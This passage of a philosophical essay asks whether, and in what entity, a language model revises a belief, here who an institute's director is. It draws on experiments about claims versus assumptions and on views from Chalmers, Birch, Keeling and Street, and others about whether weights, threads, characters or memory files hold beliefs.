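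Li and colleagues ran a coin version of this second test. Some prompts reported a source's claim about the probability of heads, and others told the model to assume a probability. The researchers then added sixteen new tosses and measured the evidence weight of the claim or assumption, using the same questions as before about the next hundred tosses and the next one:

| Model | Claim, next hundred | Assumption, next hundred | Claim, next toss | Assumption, next toss |
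|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not revised | Not revised | 54 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 288 | Not revised | 10 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 205 | Not revised | 23 | Not revised |
| Qwen3-32B | 77 | Not revised | 5.5 | Not revised |
| Gemma-3-27B | 95 | Not revised | 6.0 | 433 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | Not revised | 4.2 | 163 |

Before the new tosses, the models' answers to the question about the next hundred tosses mostly stayed close to the stated probability, whether it was a claim or an assumption. The difference appeared only after the new tosses gave the models a reason to change their answers. Five of the six then kept to the assumption but moved somewhat away from the claim, as we would expect if they were distinguishing supposition from testimony. Llama-3.1-8B did not distinguish them under either question.

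Four models did revise the assumption when the question was about the next toss, but this isn't always a mistake. The weakest instruction was only to assume a probability, which a person might reasonably take as a starting point. The strongest was to treat it as exact regardless of any observations, and the figures combine the results for these two instructions and a third of intermediate strength. The experiment also had no question about what the probability really was, so it leaves open whether a model that keeps to an assumption can still say what it would believe without it.

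How a model treats sources is another sign, because people need to consider where a claim came from when they are trying to find out whether it is true, but not when they accept it just for the sake of a conversation. Even Qwen3-32B, which handled unreliable sources best in the coin tests, trusted them too much. When the prompt said that the source had been right 55 per cent of the time, the model's answers followed the source's claims with a slope of 0.82, where an ideal reasoner's slope would have been 0.55. Gemma-3-27B at first trusted the reliable and the unreliable source equally. This somewhat supports the idea that these models simply go along with what the text states, at least when they answer straight away. But gullible people also trust sources too much, and we usually say that they believe what they hear.

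The last sign is whether the model uses the claim for anything outside its stated purpose. Suppose the user writes "For this letter, treat B as the director", and later asks whom to phone about a flood at the institute. The model should name A for the phone call. After the official notice, it should name B for both the letter and the call.

However, an assumption can stay within its purpose for less interesting reasons. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to assume a probability of heads, it repeated this probability when asked for an estimate but hardly used it when continuing a list of tosses, with a slope of 0.09. After the model had written out sixteen imaginary tosses, its continuation followed the assumption with a slope of 0.93. The assumption spread because of what the model had written, without any new reason to think it true, so the first result doesn't show that the model was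 keeping the assumption apart from everything else. A test of this kind should therefore include several unrelated tasks and give the supposition and the notice the same chance to spread.

Lampinen and colleagues take two findings as support for role-play. Explicitly fictional stories had a weaker effect, and a scripted conversation affected Gemma about as much as one it had taken part in. The second finding wouldn't help to identify pretence in the director case. An official notice is equally good evidence whether the model or someone else wrote the earlier replies, so it should have the same effect either way.

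Someone who is pretending usually keeps track of how things really are. The child pretending to be an elephant doesn't expect to eat hay for dinner, and she stops the game if she hurts herself. If the model was only pretending that B was the director, we should be able to find a similar limit within the conversation. For example, we could tell it that the exercise is over and ask where to send an urgent legal document. If it now named A, with the notice still in its context window and nothing to suggest that the notice was false, it would have been pretending. If it still named B, then naming A in a new conversation wouldn't show that it had been pretending in the earlier one, just as Molaison's question about his uncle's next visit didn't show that he had been pretending to grieve.

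## Which thing holds the belief

When people say that the model changed its mind about the director, "the model" could mean the weights, which the developer copies to many machines; one of those machines; the conversation in which the user pasted the notice; or the helpful assistant who seems to be taking part in that conversation. These didn't all change in the same way, so the result of Smith's test depends on which of them holds the belief.

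In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this the individuation problem. They point out that even someone who treats a language model's mind as a useful fiction faces it, since she still has to say which answers belong to the same mind.

### The weights and the machines that run them

If the belief belongs to the model in the strict sense, meaning the function defined by its weights, then the notice didn't change it, and a reset doesn't either. At most, the notice led the model to act on its existing disposition to answer "A" unless shown otherwise.

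In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers argues that the things users talk to aren't models in this sense. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons: a model is an abstract object that might never run, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it.

The point about change doesn't help with the director, because the dispute is over whether something with fixed weights can revise a belief. The point about behaviour is more useful. A model that answers "A" without the notice and "B" with it could be following a single consistent policy, but it is harder to find one set of beliefs behind a model that plays a physician in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in the next.

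The machine that runs the weights is a poor candidate for what holds the belief. It does change when it processes the notice, because its memory fills with new keys and values. But providers can spread one conversation over several machines, and each machine handles many conversations. Suppose a machine in New York answers "A", and the provider sends the next message, which contains the notice, to a machine in Texas. The Texas machine processes the question, the answer "A" and the notice together, and answers "B". Neither machine has changed its answer in this conversation. If both messages had gone to New York, that machine would have switched to "B" for this user while still answering "A" to everyone else. So if the machine held the belief, whether any belief was revised would depend on how busy the servers were.

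### A new believer at every step

Jonathan Birch thinks that no single thing is present throughout a conversation. Each step is a separate processing event, and one may run in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he calls users' feeling that one companion or assistant is answering them the "persisting interlocutor illusion". He allows that a single forward pass might have mental states, but denies that anything connects the passes well enough to make them one subject.

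If each pass is a separate believer, none of them revised a belief. The pass that produced "A" ended, and its belief with it, before the user pasted in the notice. A later pass processed the whole conversation and produced "B", but it had never believed that A was the director. Each pass also produces only one token, so no pass writes a whole letter to B, and all of them have ended by the time of the reset.

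A revision could still happen within one forward pass if the early layers represented A as the director and the later layers represented B. Lampinen and colleagues saw no such shift between layers in their role-play conversations.

Birch compares chatbots to a medical practice in which patients see a different doctor each time. Even if every doctor leaves a full transcript for the next, the patient hasn't been seeing the same doctor. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that different doctors have different memories and habits, while two copies of a model don't. They think that if the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, the two would presumably be psychologically continuous, meaning that the earlier doctor's mental states would lead to the later one's the way an experience leads to a memory.

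Beckmann and Butlin reply that forward passes share much more than a transcript. In Llama 3 70B, the pass for the 101st token draws on the 100 earlier positions through 64,000 separate links. Some of the information passed this way looks like a plan. When Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the first word. Attention carried this representation forward, and it influenced the words that led up to "rabbit".

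The software can rebuild all the links from the text and the weights, so their number is less impressive than it sounds. Birch could therefore insist that only the transcript carries over from one step to the next. But what a model gets from a transcript depends on its weights. A copy of the same model will rebuild nearly the same plan for the half-written line, while a different model might finish it with another rhyme. Unlike Birch's doctors, the passes in a conversation share a way of reading the record as well as the record itself.

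Birch also argues that each step does too little to determine the next, because the software picks words partly by chance. This could matter for a rhyme but matters less for the director, since the notice stays in the input whichever words the software picks.

### The conversation as the believer

Chalmers thinks that users talk to threads, which he describes as virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation. If one running copy of a model handles a message and the provider sends the whole conversation to another copy for the next message, the second copy is the successor of the first. A thread is a chain of these successors. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers as saying that the successor relation is roughly a memory relation.

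If the thread is the believer, the director case contains a complete revision. The thread was disposed to answer "A", read the notice, and from then on answered "B" and addressed its letters to B. The reset starts another thread, which has never had the notice, and doesn't return the first thread to its old belief. If the user deletes the old conversation, the first thread ends still believing that B is the director. If she reopens it instead, the thread continues with the same belief.

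Chalmers draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which employees have an operation that separates their memories of work from all their other memories. If an employee learned at the office that B had taken over, she would still think at home that A was in charge. It seems natural to say that her office self changed its mind and her home self didn't. Someone who identifies a person with her body could say instead that one person had a belief she couldn't access at home. According to Congdon, Chalmers is more sympathetic to the view that psychological links make someone the same person over time, but doesn't try to settle that debate. The parallel is imperfect because the office self comes back each morning with its memories, while many threads end after an afternoon.

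Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to threads without claiming that they have real beliefs. In the definition Congdon quotes from him, a system quasi-believes p if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Interpretivists think this is enough for real belief, and the prefix lets Chalmers use their definition without agreeing with them. The thread had a quasi-belief about A and lost it when the notice arrived.

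Chalmers admits that it takes little to have quasi-beliefs, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has them. Congdon objects that the term therefore leaves open whether a language model has actual beliefs, which he thinks philosophers must eventually settle. His objection is fair, but the term also leaves open what holds the quasi-belief. The answer is obvious for the vacuum cleaner, which is one machine with one map, but not for a language model.

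Congdon also doubts that threads are real units. He imagines software that switches between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet after every token. He has not tried this, but he expects the text would still be coherent. He concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens.

Because a conversation can change models, Beckmann and Butlin choose a different holder, the virtual instance, which is one model running in one conversation on whatever machines. When a provider switches models partway through, the new model can't use the old model's keys and values and has to process the text again, so they think a new mind takes over. They accept that the new model may recreate some of the old representations, such as those of the conversation's topic. In the director example, the choice between a thread and a virtual instance makes little difference. If the provider switched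 models after the notice, the new model would presumably answer "B" too. If the holder is the thread, it would keep its revised belief, and if the holder is the virtual instance, a second one would form the same belief from the same text.

Threads can also split. Many chat programs let a user edit an earlier message. If she replaces the notice with a question about parking, the conversation has two versions that share the same first answer, but one later answers "B" and the other "A". The old belief was lost only in the version that answers "B". And if the notice had been in the first message, no earlier part of the thread could have believed that A was the director. The thread would have formed a belief about B without giving one up, although the weights and the notice were the same.

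### The character as the believer

The believer might instead be the character that the model plays in the thread, usually a helpful assistant. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) describe chatbots this way in *Role play with large language models*. In one example, a model trained on text up to 2021 gives France as the football world champions, although Argentina won in 2022. The paper explains that the model is playing the role of a knowledgeable person in 2021. Similarly, "A" would belong to a role set before the change of director, and the notice would update the role. There need not be an actor behind the role who believes either answer.

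In another of their examples, a chatbot says it has thought of an object for a guessing game, but it hasn't settled on one. If the user repeatedly asks for the answer from the same point in the conversation, the chatbot may name a different object each time, and each will fit its earlier replies. In the director case, however, the model answers "B" in about 95 of 100 attempts from the same point, so the role it plays after the notice includes a definite view about who the director is.

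Keeling and Street go further and argue that the character plausibly has a mind of its own. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which is one that can be described more briefly than by listing all its parts. In the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off by simple rules, a "glider" is a shape that moves across the grid. Someone who recognises a glider can predict what will happen without working out every square. In the same way, someone who takes the character to believe that B is the director can predict the letters, the contract and the guest list, which nobody could practically predict by calculating with the weights.

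They compare the character with two things they think don't have minds. When two friends play a queen and a bard in Dungeons & Dragons, the queen's wishes help to predict what happens. But the player's own wishes and her ideas about the queen predict it just as well, and they still apply when the friends stop to argue about the rules, so there is no need to suppose that the queen has a mind too. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball called Wilson. Two people who tried to predict what Wilson would do from its thoughts would have no reason to agree, because the ball doesn't respond to them. A chatbot's character does respond, so different users can test the same prediction.

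To show that the character isn't like the queen, Keeling and Street have to show that the model has no mind that would make the character's unnecessary. They cite suggestive but thin early evidence that, outside dialogues with users, chat models can produce output that makes no psychological sense. They address the whole argument to people who accept that successful prediction is enough for having mental states. They also exclude very simple roles. If a user writes "You are a pirate", that instruction and the model's training to continue text may explain the pirate talk without any mind. The bare answer "B" might have a similar explanation, because the model could just be repeating the name in the notice. The case for a believing character therefore depends on the letters and the other tasks.

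Keeling and Street hold that a character is only potential until a conversation brings it out. If they are right, the character gave up its belief about A when the user pasted in the notice, and a new conversation presumably brings out a new character with the same manners and the old information.

They also suggest that when a prompt suddenly gets a model to ignore its trained limits, one character may have replaced another. The first character's beliefs would then disappear without being revised. Something like this may have happened in the conversation where the model came to describe itself as a god. In the director case, only the assistant's information changes, and it is as polite and careful after the notice as before.

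Someone could also treat the assistant as one character that appears in all of a model's conversations. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable profile with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, and they take seriously the idea that it could help to mark out a mind across conversations as well as within one. But the same polite assistant tells one user "B" and another "A", so a persona that covers both conversations has no single view about the director, even if its values are consistent.

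### A model with a notebook

The remaining candidate is the model together with a memory file that lasts from one conversation to the next. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that beliefs can depend on text outside a person's head. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he reads in the notebook that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does the same job for him as memory does for Inga.

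They don't count everything that someone could look up. The notebook qualifies because of how Otto uses it:

- he relies on it constantly, and seldom acts without consulting it when it is relevant
- he can get at the information easily
- he trusts what he finds there without checking it
- he accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary.

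Suppose the software saves "B became director in March" and puts it into every new conversation. The model can then always use the sentence, and it answers "B" without checking further. The sentence also roughly meets the last condition, because it comes from a conversation in which the model accepted the notice. By these standards, the model and the file together believe overnight that B is the director, and a reset doesn't bring back the belief about A. The case is weaker if the software has to search for the entry and sometimes misses it, just as Otto's case would be weaker if he sometimes left his notebook at home.

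The weights still favour "A", but the weights and context together can still believe something else. If the museum had moved and Otto still vaguely remembered its old address, we would judge his belief by where he went.

The pasted notice meets the first three conditions only while the conversation lasts. During that time it meets them better than Otto's notebook does, because Otto has to remember to look in his notebook, whereas the notice is part of the input for every message. The comparison therefore supports counting the notice as part of the thread, but not as part of anything that continues after the thread ends.

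One objection is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the museum's location only when he reads the address. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds an unnecessary step, since nobody says that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. The reply is less convincing for a chatbot, because Otto looks after his notebook himself, whereas a provider stores the chatbot's memory file and could attach it to a different model. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object more generally that something can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. Someone who thinks the weights hold the belief could agree that the model and memory file together believe "B" and still say that the model alone believes "A".

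### Whether choosing a holder settles the matter

The candidates give different results for the director case:

| Holder | What the notice does | What a reset does | Revised belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as fixed weights | Displays a conditional disposition | Nothing | No |
| A running machine | Changes its answer in one of many conversations | May move the user to another machine | Depends on the routing |
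| A single forward pass | Forms part of the input to later passes | Nothing, since the earlier passes are over | No |
| The thread | Replaces "A" with "B" | Starts another thread, which answers "A" | Yes |
| The character in the conversation | Changes its information but not its traits | Brings out a new character with the old information | Yes |
| The model with a lasting memory file | Replaces "A" with "B", which the software saves | Leaves "B" in place if the software supplies the entry | Yes |

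People can easily choose whichever holder gives the result they want. Someone who thinks only weight changes count will choose the model, and someone impressed by the letters will choose the thread. The choice helps answer the question only if the reasons for it would make sense to someone who had never considered the notice.

Beckmann and Butlin list five requirements that Chalmers sets for the thing that users talk to. It should do the processing behind the replies, last through the conversation, and be a single unified system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent and match the ones that a theory attributes to it. None of these requirements is about revising beliefs. The requirement to last through a conversation suits the question of what users are talking to, but a developer who asks what she is about to release will want something that lasts from one conversation to the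 next.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, use prediction to decide which thing holds the belief. On their view, as Beckmann and Butlin explain it, the holder is the thing whose behaviour we can predict by attributing to it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Goldstein and Lederman agree with Chalmers that the model fails this test. The limit on fine division also counts against treating each forward pass as a believer, since positing two hundred believers explains a letter to B no better than positing one.

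An example in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) suggests that a single conversation, rather than the model's weights, holds the belief. A model used the invented name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. The hypothesis that it intended the two names to be equivalent explains both what it wrote and how it would answer further questions about "Marion Starlight". In a new conversation without the earlier text, nothing would lead the same weights to connect the names. The paper acknowledges that interpretationism may seem counterintuitive as an account of belief.

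These reasons favour a thread, a virtual instance or a character without assuming that the notice revised anything, so choosing one of these holders doesn't just restate the view that the belief changed. But the reasons may not persuade someone who thinks that only a conscious being can have beliefs. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Birch argues that the only plausible candidates for consciousness here are single forward passes and physical implementations of models. If he is right, that person would have to choose between a forward pass, which never revises a belief, and a physical implementation, whose revisions depend on the routing.

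### Opposite beliefs at the same time

Two threads can disagree about who the director is, just as two members of staff can. It is less clear whether the model can believe that A is the director while a thread that depends on it believes that B is. Similarly, the institute's official records might still name A after every employee has heard about B, and we could say that the institute's position differs from what its staff believe. This is untidy but not contradictory, because the institute and its staff hold the two positions separately. Beckmann and Butlin are also open to the possibility that language models host several minds of different kinds.

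Still, Keeling and Street's argument about the queen is a reason not to add a believer that explains nothing new. If the model held the belief, we would expect tomorrow's conversation to begin with "A". We would expect the same if each new thread started with that belief, which the threads' shared training would explain.

Suppose a thousand pupils learn from the same outdated textbook that A is the director. Each pupil believes it, but nobody would say that the textbook does. A model differs from a textbook because it also produces the answers. But if each answer "A" already expresses the belief of a particular thread, attributing a separate belief to the model explains little more. A developer can still say that the model believes A is the director, as shorthand for what new threads start with.
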